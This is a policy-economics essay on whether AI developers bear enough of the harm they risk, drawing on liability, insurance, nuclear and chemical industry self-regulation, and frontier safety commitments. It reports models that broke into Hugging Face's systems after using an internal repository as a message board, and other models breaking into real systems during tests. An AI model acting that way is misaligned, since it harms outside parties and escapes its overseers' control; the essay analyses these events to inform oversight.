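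Two dangers with the same expected loss can give very different values of σ, depending on the size of the possible harm. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reported that a share sale in November valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Suppose that a company of that size causes the catastrophe, and that a court could seize all of its value. If the $200 billion in the model stands for a 10% chance of a $2 trillion disaster, the company could pay three-quarters of the damage, and liability alone would make σ 0.75. If it stands for a 1% chance of a $20 trillion disaster, the company could pay only 7.5%. Once the damage exceeds the company's value, a worse disaster doesn't increase what the company pays. The true shares would be lower in both cases, because the company's stock would crash after a catastrophe and leave less to seize.

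Liability could therefore work fairly well for the kind of damage Amodei described in September, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, if courts held the developer responsible, but it works worst for the disasters people fear most.

The type of liability rule also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell found that negligence rules work better when assets are small, because a company that takes due care owes nothing, while under strict liability care only makes it less likely to owe damages. A negligence rule would be difficult to apply to AI because a court would have to decide what due care means, and developers themselves disagree about that.

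A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance, even though insurance could cover losses beyond its assets. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have to bear. Insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can see what they do and charge accordingly. If the insurer can't see how well the electricity company trains its operators, the company has less reason to train them once it has cover. An insurer of AI developers might need the sort of access that embedded evaluators now have.

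Insurers can also pay only a limited amount. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover in total, and noted that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Anthropic warned prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

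Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thought Alphabet and Meta could easily pay a $20 billion bill but that it could bankrupt some of the start-ups. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, a twenty-fifth of its value in November, so that part of his analysis is out of date. He was surprised to conclude that companies' inability to pay for the harm they cause was not the industry's main problem. He worried more about the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that helps rivals as much as the company that pays for it. However, the $20 billion bill he considered is a thousandth of the cost of the larger disaster above.

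Governments could require developers to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such rules can make companies more careful but can also keep out those with few assets, including some whose activities would do more good than harm. In AI, the companies kept out would mostly be newcomers. An earlier version, *Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances* (Shavell, 2002), concluded that asset requirements are worthwhile only when the victims are not the company's customers. Customers can refuse to buy from a company they think is dangerous, but Hugging Face had no such choice when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

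Congress is considering ways to make developers bear more of the harm. A bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators from both parties want criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Shavell had suggested criminal penalties for people with too little money to pay for the harm they cause, because they can still fear prison.

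Reputation also adds to σ, since an accident at one developer can hurt the others. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic listed this among the risks to its business.

### Whether everyone has the same interest in avoiding extinction

Developers have a reason to prevent extinction even without a court or regulator, because it would kill them along with everyone else. That alone doesn't make extinction an exception to all this, because the restraint they choose in the model depends on how much they have to lose compared with what they would give up by holding back.

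US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used this figure to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). Jones concluded that in most of his scenarios the country should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI, even if people care only about themselves.

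The same $100,000 is small for an insider. Fore reported that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion of its shares at the offering price, or roughly $44 million each. If removing a 1% risk of death lowered the share price by more than about a quarter of one percent, the average employee would lose more than the $100,000 that the standard figure assigns to the added safety. Each of the seven founders held about $19.9 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of it, but $100,000 is a tiny fraction even of the remaining 20%.

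Individual holdings vary widely around the average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cited an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, which leaves about half of the staff with less. For someone with $2 million in shares, $100,000 is 5% of their holdings.

Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $530 million for Anthropic's 5,300 employees and $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. For the staff of five companies of Anthropic's size, it would be worth $2.65 billion. If we put these values into the model with c at $200 billion, the companies would choose restraint of about 0.013, while the public would want 1. The insiders face the same danger as everyone else, but they are so few that their own lives are a tiny share of the loss.

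One reply is that $10 million is too low a value for a rich person's life. Jones notes that life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and puts the value of the average American's remaining life at about 180 times a year's consumption. By that ratio, someone who spends $1 million a year would pay $1.8 million to avoid a 1% risk of death. This weakens the argument from large shareholdings a lot, because a second $20 million buys much less happiness than the first, and money is of no use after death. Still, $1.8 million is only about 4% of the average employee's stake, and restraint could easily cost more than that.

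The risk may also be far above 1%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* noted that one of Jacob Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic put the odds of extinction at more than 10%. Amodei's estimate is between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. At the standard value of $10 million per life, a 10% risk of death comes to $1 million. But that standard is meant for small risks, and few people with $44 million would accept a one-in-ten chance of death for another million. The calculation therefore understates how much someone who believes these estimates should fear for his life. But the value of a particular measure depends on how far it lowers the risk. A delay that cut the risk from 20% to 19.9% would be worth $10,000 on the standard figure.

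Insiders also have families, and may care about people who are not yet born. Someone who valued the lives of a spouse and two children as highly as his own would pay $400,000 to avoid a 1% risk to all four. Jones includes a term for future generations but sets it to zero in his main results. An employee with $44 million in shares would accept a 10% fall in their value to remove a 1% risk only if human survival were worth at least $440 million to him, or 44 standard lives. Some people surely do care that much. The founders' pledges suggest that they don't mainly want the money for themselves, though people who plan to give shares away may still want them to be valuable.

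Self-interest can even favour speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considered only the interests of people now alive. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die and advanced AI might prevent that. On this view, even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger risks than humanity as a whole should.

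People alive now may gain decades of life if AI arrives sooner. Those born a century from now would lose little from a ten-year delay but would lose everything if humanity died out. So an insider who is afraid of dying might want to go faster, while one who cares about future generations has more reason to slow down. The shared-fate argument relies on the fear of death, but concern for other people would bring insiders closest to the public's choice.

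### Which assumptions drive the results

The factor n comes from the assumption that the firms split the insiders' loss equally, whoever caused it. This fits a shared danger such as extinction, but not a lawsuit, in which the firm at fault pays. If each firm paid a share σ of the harm caused by its own lack of restraint, it would choose σpL/c without any norm, the same level the group would choose. Norms would then matter only for losses that the firms suffer together.

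The results also depend on the first precautions being cheap. If each unit of restraint instead cost the same, with full restraint costing $100 billion, the public would still want all of it, because it would prevent $200 billion of expected loss. The insiders would save only $20 billion, so they would choose none, and even a perfectly enforced norm would achieve nothing.

The firms must also judge the danger correctly. If they believed p was half its true value, the group would choose half as much restraint, so Trout's worry about overconfident founders matters here.

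The public might choose less than pL/c too. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) estimated the value of a life implied by US spending on deflecting asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone. It was about $750,000 per American, a tenth of Jones's comparable figure. People may not see extinction as the sum of so many deaths, or may find such small risks hard to grasp. Chevalier also pointed out that a country that pays to reduce the danger protects every other country, so each is tempted to leave the cost to the rest. A norm among American companies would not remove that temptation.

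Finally, the model assumes that the average level of restraint determines the risk. The least careful developer might matter more, since one escaped system could be enough to cause the harm. If the risk depended only on the least careful firm, none of the five would gain by dropping below 0.1 while the others stayed there, so they could keep a norm at that level without punishing anyone. But in that case, if a sixth developer outside the group took no precautions, the five firms' restraint would not reduce the risk at all.

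## Shared reputation and threatened regulation as reasons to protect outsiders

Suppose a drunk customer leaves one of the five pubs, drives off and kills a pedestrian. People in the next town may not know which pub served him, so they avoid the whole square, and the council starts to discuss a nine o'clock closing time for every pub. The other four landlords lose money over a death they did not cause. This gives them a reason to stop a careless colleague from serving drunks, even if they don't care about pedestrians.

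Shared reputation and threatened regulation both make insiders bear part of an outsider's loss, which in the model means a higher σ. If one developer's accident would cost each of five developers $10 billion in lost business, the developer taking the risk counts only its own $10 billion of the group's $50 billion loss. The other four would gain if they could make it more careful.

### How the two pressures work and where they fail

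Chemical companies felt both pressures in the 1980s. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, though those living within a few miles of a plant did. King and Lenox called the industry's good name a "reputational" commons, which any member could spoil for the rest.

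Regulation also spreads the consequences of an accident. Voters demand action, and legislators usually write one law for the whole industry, including the careful companies. An industry may avoid this by showing that it can police itself. Lenox (2004) noted in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the chemical companies' trade association gave this as one of its reasons for regulating its members. The association argued that it could cut pollution at a lower cost than the government could.

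Neither pressure works unless people notice the harm and trace it to the industry. If a chemical slowly raises cancer rates in a town, nobody may ever connect the two. King and Lenox compared chemical companies with fishermen, who suffer directly when they overfish. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging its reputation, so a trade association can help its members by improving public opinion of them even if they pollute as much as before.

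The blame may also stay with one firm. If customers can tell companies apart, they will leave the careless one, and its rivals may even gain. Each company then has a strong reason to be careful itself but little reason to police the others.

Even when everyone shares the blame, some companies will let others do the work. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, noted that companies can get many of an association's benefits, such as lobbying, without joining. A company can also join, sign the code and change nothing. Nash found that codes had emerged only in industries that the public and government saw as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

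Finally, these pressures usually build after an accident, so they protect outsiders only if the first accident is small enough to learn from. The reforms that followed Bhopal came too late for the people killed there. If the first serious AI accident were a catastrophe of the kind developers warn about, it might destroy the industry and leave few people alive to demand reform.

### The institute that nuclear operators founded

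In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at all of them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees gave the first in-depth account of what followed and judged it a surprising success for self-regulation. The title describes the operators' position, since a bad accident at any plant could turn the country against all of them. INPO likewise wrote in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) that operators supported it because they recognised that one company's actions affected them all.

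INPO inspects each plant about every two years. A team of 15 to 20 people, including reactor operators from other companies, examines maintenance, training and radiation protection, and watches the staff handle simulator exercises. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments like these. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced).

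INPO tells the company's chief executive the rating in private. Chief executives also meet several times a year and must attend a meeting on the plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, told the magazine that he always knew what was going on at the utility's nuclear plant in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal units in Ohio. The meetings work rather like gossip among the ranchers of Shasta County, except that trained inspectors supply the facts.

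If a company doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take it up with the company's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had not done so as of 2007, but it warned that suspension would make it harder for the company to get insurance. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also reads INPO's evaluation reports, which let it see how careful each company is, as Shavell's argument about insurance requires.

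A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backs up these private penalties. It licenses and inspects the plants and can shut them down. King and Lenox noted that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If a company hasn't reported a defect that the law requires it to report, INPO must make sure that the NRC learns of it.

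Federal law also makes the operators share the cost of a disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all of them must pay extra premiums after an accident if the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant where it happened. The NRC has examined the burden of these premiums in its reports to Congress.

INPO and the NRC still work together. They jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the country submitted for international review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

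### How much credit the institute deserves

By INPO's figures, the typical plant in the early 1980s ran at 63% of capacity and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant ran at more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

INPO was not responsible for all of this. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the operators gained experience and replaced worn equipment. They also had a financial reason to avoid unexpected shutdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while it is down. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, speaking for INPO, gave the companies' own teams most of the credit and shared the rest among several organisations.

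Since every operator joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, described this as a general difficulty with programmes in industries that have few companies. Large releases of radiation, the outcome that matters most to a plant's neighbours, are also so rare that researchers can't tell from a few decades of American records how much INPO reduced the chance of one.

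The inspections missed at least one serious danger. In 2002, more than twenty years after INPO began its work, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO partly blamed the plant's safety culture and had every American plant act on the lessons.

People living near a nuclear plant can't look up its rating, because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and its members keep the evaluations confidential. Confidentiality probably makes inspectors and plant staff more candid with each other, but it also means that residents have to rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to act if the industry is too lenient with one of its members.

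According to King and Lenox, Rees noted that the nuclear industry differed from the chemical industry in having fewer companies, government regulation that reduced competition, and the NRC as an outside enforcer. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely. A utility could lend an engineer to inspect a plant in another state without losing customers to that plant's owner. INPO reported that the sharing continued after deregulation brought some competition, and its members promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage. OpenAI would take a bigger risk by letting an Anthropic engineer watch it train a model, which is one reason to use independent evaluators instead.

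### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In 1989 the trade association for American chemical companies created Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. The programme has ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and emergency planning. The codes specify what activities companies must carry out but set no targets for the results. Under the pollution code, for example, a company must work on "ongoing reduction of wastes" but chooses how much to reduce and how.

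In its first decade, the programme relied on companies to assess their own progress each year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not expelled any when King and Lenox studied the programme. One of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

King and Lenox tested the programme with emissions reports that factories have to send to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, as were companies that polluted more than expected.

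Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies had joined or left after the programme began. They therefore did not insist that membership made companies worse, but they found no sign that it made them better. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by almost half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have put more pressure on the companies outside it.

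Such comparisons are hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join. If those that found it hardest to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to a given plant's pollution. Their earlier paper gave the example of Dow, a chemical company. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. Its Louisiana plant then joins too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. This reasoning would fail if the New Jersey clean-up also taught Dow how to cut pollution in Louisiana.

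Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of progress. The earlier paper, which covered 2,735 plants, found no average reduction in pollution for a given plant size, and found increases of 7–9% in air pollution in only some of its tests. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that taking part reduced pollution.

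Responsible Care had a different effect on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that the programme reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. They calculated that even this smaller reduction prevented losses of $180 million a year.

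The same programme thus seems to have prevented accidents but not reduced pollution, and may have increased it. An explosion makes the news, injures the company's workers and wrecks its equipment. A small rise in routine emissions does none of these things, even if the company has to report it to the government. The results fit the idea that shared reputation protects outsiders mainly from harms they would notice, but a company's wish to protect its own workers and equipment could also explain them.

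Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that one chemical company's accident harmed other companies more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the companies set up their new institution. If the companies had become safer, they had earned this reduction. But it also weakened the pressure that had led them to regulate themselves, because a company that suffers less from other companies' accidents has less reason to help prevent them.

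### What certification changed

In 2005, Responsible Care made it mandatory for members to have outsiders certify their compliance. King and Lenox had called for something similar, suggesting that self-regulation might need penalties from "informed outsiders", who would be impartial and know enough to judge a company's performance. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a government report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme.

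Third-party certification has had little measurable effect on pollution or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible change in members' emissions relative to other plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they should have detected a large one.

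One likely reason is that the codes set no targets for results. A certifier can confirm that a company has a plan to reduce waste even if the waste doesn't fall. Certifiers also have little power to penalise a company that fails. King listed impartial evaluation as one feature of effective programmes, but he thought such programmes also needed the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaign groups to discipline members. The embedded evaluators at AI companies have better access than most certifiers, but they can't fine a developer or stop it from training a model.

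### Why a self-regulator does just enough

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modelled how strictly an industry body such as the New York Stock Exchange would enforce rules against fraud if it cared only about its members' welfare. In the model, a client gives an agent money to invest. The client can't see how well the investment did, so the agent can falsely report a bad result and keep the difference. The self-regulator can find out the truth at some cost, and it decides in advance what share of reported bad results to investigate.

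Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, explained that the cheapest way for the client to keep the agent honest is to punish him for lying, but that this works only if he is likely to be caught. Otherwise the client has to offer him a bonus for reporting a good result, large enough that he earns more by being honest than by lying. If the self-regulator rarely investigates, clients have to pay large bonuses, so agents profit from lax enforcement even if none of them commits fraud. The self-regulator still investigates some cases, because otherwise too many clients would take their money elsewhere.

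Now suppose a government that cares about the clients can also investigate. Its investigations cost more because it knows less about the business, and it decides how many to make after seeing what the self-regulator does. Clients pay for all the investigations, so the government's more expensive ones drive some clients away, which also hurts the agents. The self-regulator can prevent this by investigating as often as the government would have alone, because the government then has no reason to step in.

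Van Koten and Ortmann turned the model into a game and had people play the self-regulator and the government. In the main version, each could investigate none of the bad results, 32% of them or 67%. If the government did nothing, the self-regulator's best choice was 32%, which gave the agents 17 points and the clients 7. With the government able to respond, the outcomes changed:

| Self-regulator investigates | Government's best response | Agents' points | Clients' points |
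|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 0% | 11 | 13 |

The self-regulator now does best at a rate of 67%. The clients get almost twice as much as before, although the government never investigates anyone. Van Koten and Ortmann found that the players behaved as predicted. In another version, where investments were more likely to succeed, the self-regulator did better by keeping its lower rate and letting the government investigate too.

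If the model is right, self-regulation protects outsiders about as much as the regulation the government would otherwise impose. That is a benefit, especially where the industry can regulate more cheaply. But it depends on the government being able to see how strict the self-regulator is and being willing to act if it is lax. The White House accord of September 2026, which left AI companies to police themselves, made such action look less likely, although some members of Congress still want tougher laws.

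The model may also be too optimistic when applied to AI, because the people it protects are clients, who can leave. Since outsiders such as Hugging Face can't leave, a self-regulator that answered only to developers would have less reason to investigate on their behalf.

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's later paper, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), found that a self-regulator's investigations could also replace penalties that clients would otherwise impose, such as refusing to deal with an agent after a bad result. This could leave the agents better off and the clients worse off. AI customers might make the same mistake if they stopped asking hard questions about a developer because it belonged to a safety body.

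### What the Hugging Face breach cost other developers

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's most powerful public model at the time. The models got onto the internet through a flaw in an internal OpenAI software repository, which they had earlier used as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted the company's admission that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

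OpenAI first treated the breach mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it later explained that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and called the intrusion the most severe of its kind it had identified. A badly secured test environment is one company's fault, but if current training methods produce models that behave like this, every developer has the problem and shares the blame.

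OpenAI suffered the most obvious harm from the breach. By late August it had paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next one, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. Such a delay gives rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, so in this respect the breach may have helped them.

The threat of regulation soon spread much further, and within days many AI companies were worried that the US government might ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models were three to six months behind the most capable closed ones, and users can sometimes remove their safeguards. On 24 July, companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter against a ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Three days after the letter came out, dozens of companies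 led by Nvidia announced an alliance to build open-source tools for defending against cyberattacks.

The companies behind the letter responded to a threat that another company's accident had created, as the theory predicts. However, they did so by lobbying against a restriction and offering to help with defence, neither of which required them to be more careful with their own models. The defensive tools could still protect outsiders if they work.

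Some reactions did more to expose risks inside the companies. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's admission may have prompted them to check their records, or made it less embarrassing to admit what had happened. Either way, the public learned of failures that could easily have stayed hidden.

Amodei wrote in September that every frontier developer should "act as if OAI-HF [the OpenAI breach] had happened to them", and warned against dismissing it as one company's failure. As the head of a rival, he might have gained by leaving the blame with OpenAI, though this would have been awkward after Anthropic's own disclosures. The measures he proposed in response would also limit Anthropic.

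There is less evidence that customers or investors punished the other developers for what OpenAI had done. AI-related stocks fell in September, but that was nearly two months after the breach became public, and it followed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Investors bought Anthropic's shares in November despite its warning that accidents elsewhere could hurt its business. The liability proposals in Congress would apply to the whole industry, but they will cost the companies little unless they become law.

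INPO only began giving chief executives an assessment of each plant's overall performance in 1983, four years after Three Mile Island, and its record of improvement covers decades. If Amodei is right that far worse breaches could be only months away, developers have much less time than the nuclear operators had to build a working inspection system after a first, fairly small accident.

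## How far frontier developers' safety promises have protected outsiders

Frontier developers have been making safety promises to governments and the public since 2023, nearly all of them voluntary.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following summer. The commitments included having outsiders help test models before release, publishing what the models could and couldn't do, and protecting unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation covered much the same issues, but Congress has still not passed such a law.

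In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues graded all 16 companies against a detailed rubric, giving credit only for what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so one that scored zero may still have protected its weights, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

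In May 2024, 16 companies, including Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

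Four more companies signed later, and by the end of 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months but took six.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had neither put a number on the risk they would accept nor named the capability at which they would pause, although the Seoul promise depends on such a limit. Low scores are partly excusable, because nobody can yet calculate the risk from an AI model as engineers can for a bridge. But Stelling and her colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52% just by copying the best practices already in its rivals'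 frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, publishes a broader safety index. In December 2025 its reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI the best overall grade, a C+. None of the eight companies got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. The reviewers may be stricter than most people, and the grades are now a year old.

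These scorecards mostly rate what companies have written or disclosed. Whether a company has broken its word is hard to settle, as a dispute over Google showed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the first safety information about it only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

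### How the promise to stop became conditional

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards and promised to pause training if its models advanced faster than it could put those safeguards in place. OpenAI published a similar framework that December.

Anthropic and OpenAI later made exceptions for competition. In 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent protection, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to remain more protective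 than the rival. Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on others adopting similar ones.

The argument for these exceptions is that a company that stops alone gives up its place to one that won't, and the public is no safer. This holds in the version of the model where the least careful developer determines the risk. But the exceptions also change who suffers when someone breaks a norm. A rancher in Shasta County retaliates against the neighbour who wronged him, whereas a developer that responds to a rival's carelessness by being less careful itself mostly harms the public.

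Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to pause even if competitors didn't. *Time* reported that under the new policy the company would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve the strongest level of security alone. It promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

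Chris Painter of METR, the evaluator that later spent the autumn at Anthropic, told *Time* the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He also worried that without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. A harsher reading is that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached. In Anthropic's defence, a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so before others rely on it.

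In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". People would have to know what Anthropic's leaders believe to tell whether the company is keeping this promise, whereas they could at least check the 2023 promise against written thresholds.

OpenAI still promises to halt at its "critical" level, though it too judges its own case.

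Developers have a better record on less drastic promises. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters against requests for help with biological weapons, although it hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. Eight days before the release, however, it narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, who could remove the filters from a stolen copy. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, complained that the company had quietly weakened its requirements.

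### The White House accord of September 2026

The government's first response to the Hugging Face breach was less open than the companies' own frameworks. In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the rules and that smaller developers were unhappy. Without access to the rules, the public can't hold companies to them.

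The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September is public. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted its terms, under which each company sets up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
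2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord's wording on hacking is the clearest protection for outsiders. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connected it to the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Hugging Face would have benefited if OpenAI had met this standard in July.

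Most of the accord is about procedure. The auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", but the developer decides what counts as intended. Responsible Care's certifiers had the same problem. The developer also chooses its auditor, whose findings go to a committee of the developer's board. None of the four layers requires the developer to publish the findings, and none limits how capable a model may become or how fast.

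OpenAI has had a board committee of this kind, for safety and security, since 2024. It has the power to delay a release, but the breach happened anyway. Basu noted that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. A committee can act on such warnings only if executives pass them on or employees can report them to it directly.

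A technology auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors too. Without such rules, auditors who do the work properly can lose business to those who don't, because a developer that is free to choose its auditor has some reason to prefer one who is cheap and asks few questions.

The accord has no penalty for companies that ignore it and no one to enforce it. Mascellino wrote that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signers accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could become useful if the AI executives held each other to account, as the heads of nuclear companies do, but the AI executives have no equivalent of INPO's ratings or of the NRC.

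Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force gives senior officials responsibility for the subject, but it didn't add a penalty to the accord. Two months later, Amodei said the accord had "advocated" outside evaluation across the industry.

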